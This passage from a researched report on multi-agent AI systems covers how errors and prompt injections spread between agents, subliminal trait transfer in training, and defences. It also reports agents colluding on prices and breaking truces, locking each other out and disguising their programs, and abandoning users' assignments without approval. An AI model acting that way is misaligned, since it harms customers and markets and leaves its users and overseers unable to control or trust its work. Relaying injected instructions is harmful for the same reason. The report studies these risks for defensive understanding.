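| Small-world | 0.98 | No | 15 | 10.7 million |
| Scale-free | 0.97 | No | 11 | 5.7 million |
| Delaunay | 0.81 | No | 19 | 18.3 million |
| Everyone linked | Not tested | Yes | 3 | 2.6 million |

Sparse networks did well on colouring because each agent needed to know only its neighbours' choices. On consensus, clusters of agents settled on different values and never merged. The limit on rounds was 2*D* + 1, where *D* is the largest number of links a message needs to cross between any two agents, so sparse networks had more rounds. When every agent is linked to every other, *D* is 1 and the limit is three rounds.

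Linking every agent to every other used the fewest tokens on the consensus task, even though it created the most links. Going from 50 to 100 agents roughly quadrupled the number of links, from 1,225 to 4,950, but token use rose only from 1.15 million to 2.61 million. The quadratic formula for the number of links therefore indicates how much communication is possible, but it predicts token use poorly.

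Connecting every agent to every other agent was not the best choice for every task. When 50 agents had to form pairs, a fully connected network scored 0.24 and a scale-free network scored 0.68, though the scale-free network had more rounds. For electing a leader, full connection worked only in very small groups. Each configuration ran once, so small differences between structures mean little.

A coordinator reduces the number of links between agents but has to handle much more information. In Silo-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that a coordinator sometimes emerged without anyone appointing it. On the hardest tasks, none of the runs with such a coordinator succeeded, compared with a third of those without one. They think the volume of data overwhelmed the coordinator. Runs with a coordinator may also have been harder in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the coordinator caused the failures.

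A sensible structure for the shop would connect agents whose tasks depend on each other. The agents repairing the checkout page and the payment server need a direct link because they have to agree on a format. The agent listing affected customers needs to report only to the coordinator. If every agent needs to know the same decision, a short shared specification is probably better than passing the decision through a chain of summaries.

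### Which older failures remain in newer models

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) described many of these problems. It identified 14 types of failure from a close study of 150 traces, then built a collection of more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. System design problems made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and missing or inadequate checks 23.5%.

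Misalignment between agents and inadequate checking clearly persist in the newer models that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, where some lead agents ignore other agents and some agents accept claims without checking them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another checking failure, in which a chain of agents produced a confident forecast even though the later agents hadn't verified that the earlier ones had substantial evidence.

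Design failures persist too, but the only figures come from small models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the 2025 list to versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Design failures appeared in 88.2% of conversations before the models learned to share information better, and in 88.3% afterwards. These figures can't be compared with the 44.2% from 2025, which is a share of all failures. In larger models, the endless loops of questions and the delegated tasks that lost a price limit are probably design failures too.

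Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count on the latest models, so it is unclear which failures have become rarer. Finding out would require running old and new models on the same tasks, with the same tools and definitions of failure.

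## How do errors and hostile instructions pass from one agent to another?

An agent acts on the text in its context window, and in a multi-agent system much of that text comes from other agents. If one agent makes a mistake, or picks up a hostile instruction from a web page, the agents that read its output may act on it too. The risk is greatest when the receiving agent can't check what it reads. Most defences in current products mark or restrict such text without testing whether it is true.

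### The channels between agents

| Channel | Who can write to it? | Who reads it? | How long can it have an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation prompt | The agent that starts the sub-agent | The new sub-agent | As long as the sub-agent is in use |
| Returned report | The sub-agent | The agent that started it | For the rest of that agent's conversation |
| Transferred history | The customer, the earlier agents and their tools | The next agent | For the rest of the conversation |
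| Direct message | The user and any agent with the messaging tool | The recipient | For the rest of the recipient's session |
| Shared files and memory | Any person or agent with permission to edit them | Every agent that later opens or loads them | Until someone corrects them |
| Training data | The model that generates it and the people who select it | The model being trained | In every copy of the trained model |

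The second column lists only those who write to a channel directly. Outsiders can get text into most of these channels through an agent. For example, a supplier can't write to an online shop's main coding agent, but a sub-agent may quote the supplier's documentation in its report.

Agents may also be able to message more agents than the user realises. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code sub-agent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. It can therefore write to agents that its delegation prompt doesn't mention.

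### How an honest mistake loses its doubt

Suppose the shop wants to refund everyone affected by its double-charging bug. The lead agent asks a sub-agent to list the affected customers from a file of payment records. The file has a row for every attempted payment, including failed ones. The sub-agent isn't sure whether the file includes failed payments, assumes that it doesn't, and lists every customer with two rows for the same order. It reports 312 names without mentioning the assumption.

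The lead agent passes the list to a billing agent, which issues refunds, and to another agent, which writes apology emails. But 90 of the 312 customers paid only once, because their first attempt failed. If the report had mentioned the assumption, the lead could have checked a few customers first. Because the report left it out, the lead has no obvious reason to reopen the file.

An agent may find several interpretations almost equally plausible, but it has to return one answer, one search query or one tool call. Its output can therefore be exactly the same as if it had been confident. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence laundering. A neat format can make the problem worse, because a completed table looks as if someone has checked it.

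The paper by Shi and colleagues is mainly an argument, supported by small experiments. In one, giving the next agent a signal of the first agent's uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model tested. But the lead can't tell from a single confidence score, such as 60%, whether to reopen the file, ask the user or try another tool. Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the first model's internal state, which would preserve more information but be harder for people to inspect. The shop could more simply require every report to list its assumptions.

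Monitoring the lead's confidence is unlikely to reveal the problem. *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper, applied four standard uncertainty estimates to three open-weight models in a setup where an orchestrator relayed a sub-agent's reply. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the sub-agent's, even when the relayed content was fixed. This makes sense, because the lead's confidence that the report lists 312 customers can be high even when the list is wrong.

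A misread file can also change which work the agents do. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra found in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that uncertain information from PDFs, spreadsheets and slides can alter how a system divides a job and where it sends the parts. For example, the shop's lead agent might start a mass refund if the list has 312 customers, but send a shorter list to a person.

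### What happens when one agent is misinformed

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured how errors spread among agents that are all trying to answer correctly. They used a model to write false passages relevant to questions about common sense, facts and moral judgement. Then they gave a passage to none, one, two or all three agents in a group, without warning that it might be false. The agents discussed the question for up to five turns. In one version they then voted on the answer, and in another the last speaker's answer counted as the group's.

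Reading a relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant passages usually lowered it by at most 6 points. To isolate the effect of discussion, Becker and colleagues compared each group with three copies of the model that read the same passages, answered separately and took a majority vote.

| Agents that read the false passage | Discussion followed by a vote, compared with separate answers |
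|---|---|
| None | Almost never a clear difference |
| One of three | Never clearly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions |
| Two or three | Up to 24 points better, but not for every model and task |

When one of three agents is misinformed, the other two can outvote it, while a discussion gives it a chance to change their answers. When most of the agents are misinformed, a vote keeps the mistake, but a discussion sometimes corrects it.

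The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and because of when it spoke. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. An agent that disagreed with it was no more likely to switch to its answer than to any other dissenter's. On the common-sense questions, correct information spread better than false information.

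These debates used passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so they probably overstate the effect of an average false passage. But delegation can be riskier than debate when only one agent sees the source. In the shop, only one sub-agent read the payment file, so no other agent had an independent answer that could outvote it.

### Why it matters where the error enters

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They planted a notice in the first agent's instructions about moving a data source, which was plausible but outdated, and counted an agent as infected if it repeated or relied on the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent became infected, even in some systems that had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent.

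The 100% figure is probably close to a worst case. Agents give more weight to instructions than to ordinary reports, and these agents may have had no way to discover that the notice was out of date.

Other experiments compared the effects of errors in different parts of the system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave factual errors either to one agent or to every agent that read the shared task. They tested six ways of organising the agents, using three Qwen models, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Xie and colleagues compared errors in a supervisor with errors in a worker, using two frameworks where all messages go through the supervisor.

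| Experiment | Error given to one ordinary agent | Error given to the supervisor or to everyone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yu and colleagues, average loss of accuracy | About 2–4 points | 16–27 points |
| Xie and colleagues, infection rate in CrewAI | 15.9% | 100% |
| Xie and colleagues, infection rate in LangGraph | 9.7% | 100% |

A worker's mistake reaches the other workers only if the supervisor accepts it and passes it on. This suggests that many workers' errors will stop at the supervisor, so the supervisor's own mistakes and errors in shared instructions deserve the most careful checks. A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. The largest Qwen model had the highest accuracy before the errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent systems when every agent received them.

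#### A simple model of spread

Xie and colleagues model an error as something like an infection. Let *β* be the chance that one agent holding a false claim passes it to another in a given round. If an agent reads messages from *m* agents that all hold the claim, the chance that it adopts the claim is:

1 − (1 − *β*)ᵐ

The chance that one message infects an agent, *β*, was estimated at 0.37 for groups where agents broadcast to each other. At that rate, two messages would infect an agent 60% of the time, and four would 84% of the time. The formula treats each message as a separate chance to persuade. But four agents that repeat a claim from the same misread file provide no more evidence than one, so the recipient should ask where each got the claim.

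Agents can also drop a claim, at a rate *δ* per round. In a group of *n* agents where everyone hears from everyone, an error initially grows if *β*(*n* − 1) is greater than *δ*. With six agents and the fitted values, *β*(*n* − 1) is 1.85 and *δ* is 0.025, so the error grows rapidly. For other networks, the largest eigenvalue of the network, which roughly measures how much messages circulate, replaces *n* − 1. The rule is a poor guide to one-way chains, where nothing circulates and the eigenvalue is zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

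#### Finding where the error started

The agent with the worst output may only have inherited a problem from an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues compare each agent's decline in quality with the decline its inputs would predict. Suppose a writing agent's score falls by 0.5 and its poor inputs account for 0.4 of that, which leaves 0.1 for the agent itself. If the research agent before it fell by 0.4 despite good inputs, the research agent is the more likely source.

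In tests where the researchers disabled one agent, this method found the right agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most found it 43% of the time. Restoring the chosen agent's instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. Yu and colleagues had normal runs for comparison, which a company may not have for a new kind of task.

### Can later agents correct the mistake?

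*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors often shrink as they pass along a chain of agents. Each agent received the original question, on one of ten subjects such as DNA or the Roman Empire, and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

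The study also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as errors and amplified 7.3%. It deleted most of the rest and "corrected" some that had been right. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%, so part of the improvement involved losing correct information.

The fall in the score may have little to do with agents correcting each other. Llama's average score is identical to the average for third agents to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's average matches the average for first agents, so the main experiment seems to have used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third every time. Llama might have scored just as well without reading the other agents' answers.

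Even if the correction is real, it probably depends on what the later agents know. A model can use its training to correct a false claim about DNA, but it can't tell from a report whether the shop's payment file included failed attempts, because that information is only in the file. To correct that mistake, the lead agent needs access to the file and a reason to open it.

### When the text contains an instruction

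Prompt injection spreads through the same channels as accidental errors, but an attacker writes the injected text to make an agent do something. Giving agents separate permissions doesn't fully contain it, because an agent that reads a hostile web page can pass the page's instructions to an agent with more permissions.

When a sub-agent passes on hostile instructions from an unknown website, the agent that receives them may be easier to mislead than the sub-agent was. The sub-agent can tell where the text came from. The receiving agent sees it in a report from its own sub-agent, in the same format as useful findings and perhaps reworded as a recommendation. Unless the report identifies the source, the receiving agent can't distinguish the sub-agent's conclusion from a stranger's request.

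In 2024, researchers showed in laboratory tests that a prompt could make one AI email assistant pass the same prompt on to others. More recently, Xie and colleagues studied six frameworks in which agents divide up a job. They inserted hostile false claims and measured how often a claim reached the final product. A bare claim did so in less than 12% of runs in most cases, although the rate was 47% for one framework on one type of task. When the researchers presented the claim as official or urgent, it reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

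These high rates measure the spread of false claims, not how often a powerful agent carries out a forbidden action. An agent could repeat a false claim and still refuse a suspicious request. But the large effect of presentation suggests that agents give too much weight to how official a message looks.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests and customer service. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that hidden text in a ServiceNow record could lead the agent that read it to recruit a more powerful agent, which could then copy or change records that the author of the text had no permission to access. By default, agents on the same team could discover each other, and they acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the task.

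This was a demonstration by researchers, not a known attack on a customer. ServiceNow responded that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation. On that view, no individual part had malfunctioned. One agent had read a record, found another agent that could do the work and asked it for help. The weakness was that the system let text from an untrusted person determine what the first agent asked for.

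### What models pass on through training data

One model can also influence another without exchanging messages with it. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the model being trained picks up traits of the other model from such text, even when the text contains no reference to them.

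In a basic experiment, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a "student" model on the numbers alone and asked it for its favourite animal. When the teacher's animal was the owl, a student version of GPT-4.1 nano chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training. A teacher trained to give harmful answers could also pass on some of that tendency, even after the researchers filtered its numbers.

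The trait generally transferred only if the teacher and student shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If both models start from the same weights, a small step of training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher overall, even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

Researchers have found the effect in several models, though not in every attempt. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that others have found it in small versions of Qwen and Gemma. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. If that is right, developers who update the whole model may face less risk from it.

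The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't publish the details of its training service. Cloud and colleagues also produced a version of the effect in a small image classifier without LoRA, so the claim presumably applies only to language models.

Training changes the model itself and so affects every agent that runs on it, whereas a message sent during a job affects the agents that read it. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's data in the student's prompt instead of training on it, the student did not pick up the teacher's trait. There is therefore little reason to think that a sub-agent could pass on a hidden preference by sending another agent an ordinary list of numbers.

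The shop should be more careful if it trains its next support agent on the current one's conversations and both agents use the same base model. Filtering out conversations with obvious mistakes might not remove every unwanted habit. It would be safer to test the new agent's behaviour directly and compare it with an agent trained on data from a different model.

### What the defences catch

| Problem | Defence | What can still get through |
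|---|---|---|
| A report imitates a system message | Claude Code's scan of reports | An instruction in ordinary prose |
| An agent mistakes another agent's message for the user's | A label that identifies the sender | A false claim with a correct label |
| An agent sends another a harmful message | Review before delivery | A message that the reviewer misjudges |
| A misled agent tries to do damage | Narrow tool access | Text passed to an agent with more tools |
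| An agent repeats an honest mistake | Warnings and checks of individual claims | A claim that nobody can verify |

Claude Code's scan of a sub-agent's final report adds a backslash to text that imitates Claude Code's own output, such as a fake system reminder, so that the main agent reads it as ordinary text. It also puts a warning line at the top of reports that contain a fake reminder or mention settings for skipping permission checks. The scan doesn't remove or reword anything, and it doesn't judge whether the text is malicious, so it can flag an honest report about permission settings and miss a politely worded hostile request. The mistaken list of 312 customers would pass through unchanged.

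According to Anthropic, when one Claude Code agent messages another, the message is labeled as coming from another Claude session and not from the user. Such a message can't count as the user's approval or change a sub-agent's permission settings. But sub-agents treat messages from the agent that started them as normal directions, so if that agent has been misled, they will probably follow it, within the limits of their own permissions.

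In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agents' actions in the background, Claude Code also reviews each message between agents and can block it before delivery. If an agent claims to be relaying an approval, the classifier treats that approval as untrusted. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe the same review in other modes or give figures for how often the scan or the review catches an attack. It is also unclear how a reviewer could recognise a harmful message that looks like a normal request, such as one to refund a customer who isn't owed anything.

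There is better evidence for a much simpler measure, which is to add one sentence to the agents' prompts warning that the extra information might be unreliable. Becker and colleagues found that when all three agents had read the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents decided by vote. When the extra information was true or absent, the warning caused no statistically clear loss of accuracy. When only one agent was misinformed, it helped in some cases, by 6 to 10 points.

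An extra verifier, which listed unsupported claims before the vote, did worse. It never improved accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points for two of the models. It ran only after the agents had given their answers. The shop should therefore check the customer list before the billing agent starts issuing refunds, instead of adding a reviewer at the end.

Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate check, which splits every message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that match and sends back any that conflict. It either looks for outside evidence on the rest or forwards them with an uncertainty label, depending on the settings. The check kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

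That is a large improvement, but the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the defence. Real attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has an 11% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

Narrow tool access limits the damage when the other defences fail. Anthropic warns that its scan is no substitute for restricting what a sub-agent can reach. At the shop, an agent that reads customers' emails could have no refund tool and send the billing agent only a form with an order number, a date and an amount. Ordinary software would check the form. A hostile instruction wouldn't fit in those fields, but the amount could still be wrong, so the billing agent should compare it with the payment records before sending money.

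## How do groups of agents behave when they share a market, a machine or a decision?

Agents can fail as a group even when no mistake or hostile instruction passes between them. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so a group can crowd one resource or overlook the same problem. Groups can also settle into behaviour that no user asked for, such as keeping prices high or sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic tested several such situations in its August 2026 study, which also includes the search for security flaws and the game-building groups. All its agents ran on Claude models, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results with other models and mixed groups.

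### Why copies of a model make the same choice

In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic saw similar results in more open-ended tasks. Agents in several runs of a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group, each agent had to build something impressive and could ask what the others were building, but over half chose one of two classic programming projects.

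This can happen without the agents copying each other. A model's output depends on its weights and the text in its context window, plus some randomness in the choice of each token. If the weights are identical and the text is nearly identical, every agent has the same most likely choice, and the randomness may not change it often. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

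The tendency that produces identical branch names does more damage when agents share a limited resource. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Asking more often helps a single agent get ahead only until all the others do the same. Anthropic doesn't give the queue's capacity, so it is unclear how many jobs an orderly group would have completed.

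Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though this works only if the agents are willing to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the study, recommends request limits and waiting times that the system enforces. That seems safer because it doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, which is also why an orchestration layer should enforce budgets in code.

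### How many opinions are ten copies worth?

Suppose an online shop asks five agents whether a payment is a duplicate and follows the majority. Each agent is wrong 20% of the time. In the second row of the table, a misleading record causes all five agents to be wrong in 10% of cases, and their other errors are independent.

| | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| All errors are independent | 5.8% | 0.03% |
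| Half of each agent's errors have a shared cause | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| All errors have a shared cause | 20.0% | 20.0% |

In every row, an average of one agent in five is wrong. The other four usually outvote it when the errors are independent, but when all the errors have a shared cause, a vote among the five agents the shop pays for is no more accurate than a single agent's answer.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula to estimate how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

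*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions. For copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the correlation was about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4.

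Mixing models helped only a little. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation between agents on different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions all came from one test of common misconceptions, which may be unusually likely to produce the same errors in every model.

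Larger models from different companies also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would affect the result.

Models can also agree more often than their overall accuracy predicts because some questions are hard for all of them, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy yes-or-no questions correctly and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Both are right 70% of the time overall, so if difficulty played no part, they would give the same answer to 58% of questions. They would actually agree on about 70%, even if their errors on each type of question were independent. A high correlation therefore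 doesn't prove that similar training made the models alike. The cause matters less to the shop, because a majority vote is unreliable on the hard cases either way.

Mixing models also did little to solve the problem in groups that worked together. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed scientific papers. In the coding groups, four reviewers commented on a program over several rounds. The programs had fewer security flaws overall, but the reviewers often overlooked the same kinds of flaws, and some of those kinds became more common. Groups that combined different models often had the same blind spots.

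### How a warning can cause a traffic jam

Agents can also fail together when each one tries to predict what the others will do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads every day without exchanging messages. If *n* of the *N* agents took a road, the trip took 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so with an even split everyone's trip took 60 minutes.

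Each morning, the agents received a message naming whichever of two roads had been less crowded the day before. With copies of GPT-5.4 mini, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers were likely to see the message and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the jam lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the busy road could have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes by being the only one to switch. But in the run the researchers examined, most of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion.

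When the agents received no message, almost all of them switched roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a similar pattern in older research on the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar with limited room. When they all reason the same way, the bar alternates between too full and too empty.

Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

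The warning had a similar but smaller effect on agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, adding 3 to 5 minutes to their trips. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this overthinking. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test groups that combined different models.

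### Do agents keep prices high?

Economists study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and customers favour lower prices. The table uses the version in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, which has four sellers and a cost of 1 per item.

| Prices | Profit per seller in each round |
|---|---|
| All four charge 1.33 (the competitive price) | 0.08 |
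| All four charge 2.05 (the monopoly price) | 0.20 |
| One charges 1.50 and three charge 2.05 | 0.34 for the cheap seller, 0.08 for the others |

At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. At the monopoly price, the four sellers earn the most they can together, but any one of them can gain 0.14 in a single round by undercutting the others at 1.50. If the others respond by charging 1.33 from then on and it has to follow, it earns 0.12 less in every later round, which wipes out the gain within two rounds. Sellers that meet repeatedly can therefore keep prices high without an agreement, as long as they expect the others to respond to a price cut with their own.

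Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Anthropic describes both results as collusion. The agreements in the private channel are clear evidence of it. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition also leads identical sellers to charge the same price, though a lower one than under collusion. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were.

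#### What other pricing experiments found

Fish and colleagues found that two GPT-4 sellers reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. Older pricing algorithms could do this too, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they often needed long training. A language model needs only instructions in ordinary language, so more businesses could use one.

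Lee tested whether this still happens when the sellers use different models. The models were the cheapest from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and they couldn't communicate. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. In the table, 0% means the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit.

| The four sellers | Profit level | Average price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude only | 79% | 1.91 |
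| Gemini only | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek only | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT only | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made little profit because their prices were usually so high that customers stopped buying. A regulator who looked only at profits might mistake the low profits for a sign of competition.

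Using two models instead of one didn't reliably lower prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, another sign of how similarly copies of a model behave. The Gemini sellers' high starting price seems to have kept prices high across the market, but their partners often charged a few cents less and earned more. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market, and this result is borderline after correcting for the number of comparisons.

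Collusion broke down more easily in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 told to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. They charged only 10% more when one of them pursued only short-term profit, and 7% more when one had less information about past prices. Three long-term sellers charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

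Keppo and colleagues' result for five sellers seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that groups of up to eight colluded. The private channel could explain part of the difference, since an explicit agreement is much easier to reach than an unspoken one. The models also differ, and the two results are hard to compare without Anthropic's price levels.

The software around the model also affects the prices agents set. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price each round could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own profits and chose a range of possible prices for the next 25 rounds moved close to the competitive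 price when they played each other. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

#### Agents that make deals and break them

The research company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which competing agents manage vending machines and can email each other. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five runs with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than its predecessors had, so newer models don't always collude more.

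Agents may also break their agreements. In a later simulation with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, all three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. According to Reece (2026), recapping a TechCrunch report, Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Each agent was told to make more money than the others, which rewards betrayal more than being told simply to make a profit would.

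### When should an agent believe another agent?

Anthropic tested trust between agents in two opposite situations. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The agent could still find the liar because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. A real liar would be harder to detect if it adapted its story or worked with other scouts.

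The second situation was the group decision mentioned earlier, in which four agents each held only some of the facts. They discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts they all had favored the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The group could choose correctly only if agents mentioned those facts and the rest took them seriously.

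Over 400 runs per model, only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose the better option. The other models' groups chose it 17% to 36% of the time, while random voting by all four agents would have given it a majority 31% of the time. For most models, the discussion helped little and sometimes seems to have made the choice worse.

No single level of trust works in both situations, because a lie and a fact that only one agent knows can look the same to the agent that receives them. If the shop's agents ignore every claim that a second agent can't confirm, they block most of the liar's reports but also the decisive fact, which only one agent has. If they believe everything, they accept the lies along with the fact.

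The agents need another way to tell a lie from a hidden fact. A lie about a route contradicts what honest scouts report, but a hidden fact may be new without contradicting anything. The receiving agent could ask for the document behind a new claim, or check how often the claim's source has been right. Anthropic compares this with courts, which give less weight to witnesses with a stake in the case but still protect a lone witness.

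Ganesh and colleagues found that groups of agents running on other companies' models could also be too trusting. Agents evaluated job applicants over several rounds, and the researchers instructed one agent to favour stereotypical candidates. The other agents' scores became biased too, and stayed biased after the researchers removed that agent. Mixing models didn't prevent this.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

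In the conflict experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to port the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None of the agents knew about the others at the start. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's access, stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

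- by force, if one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, if all but one refused to continue
- by truce, if all three agreed on a way to end it
- not settled, if the conflict was still going on after four hours

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the truce came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

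#### Did the truces serve the users?

In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which version of the program performed best. The losers then gave up the task their users had set. In one case, the agent working on Rust proposed the contest after reasoning that Rust would probably win.

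*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that in the runs with a contest, the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because the agents dropped two of the three assignments without any user's approval. If the assignments were incompatible, so that at least two had to fail, that is a reason to ask the users which one should go ahead. A user might want Go because the company's programmers already know it, which a performance test would not measure.

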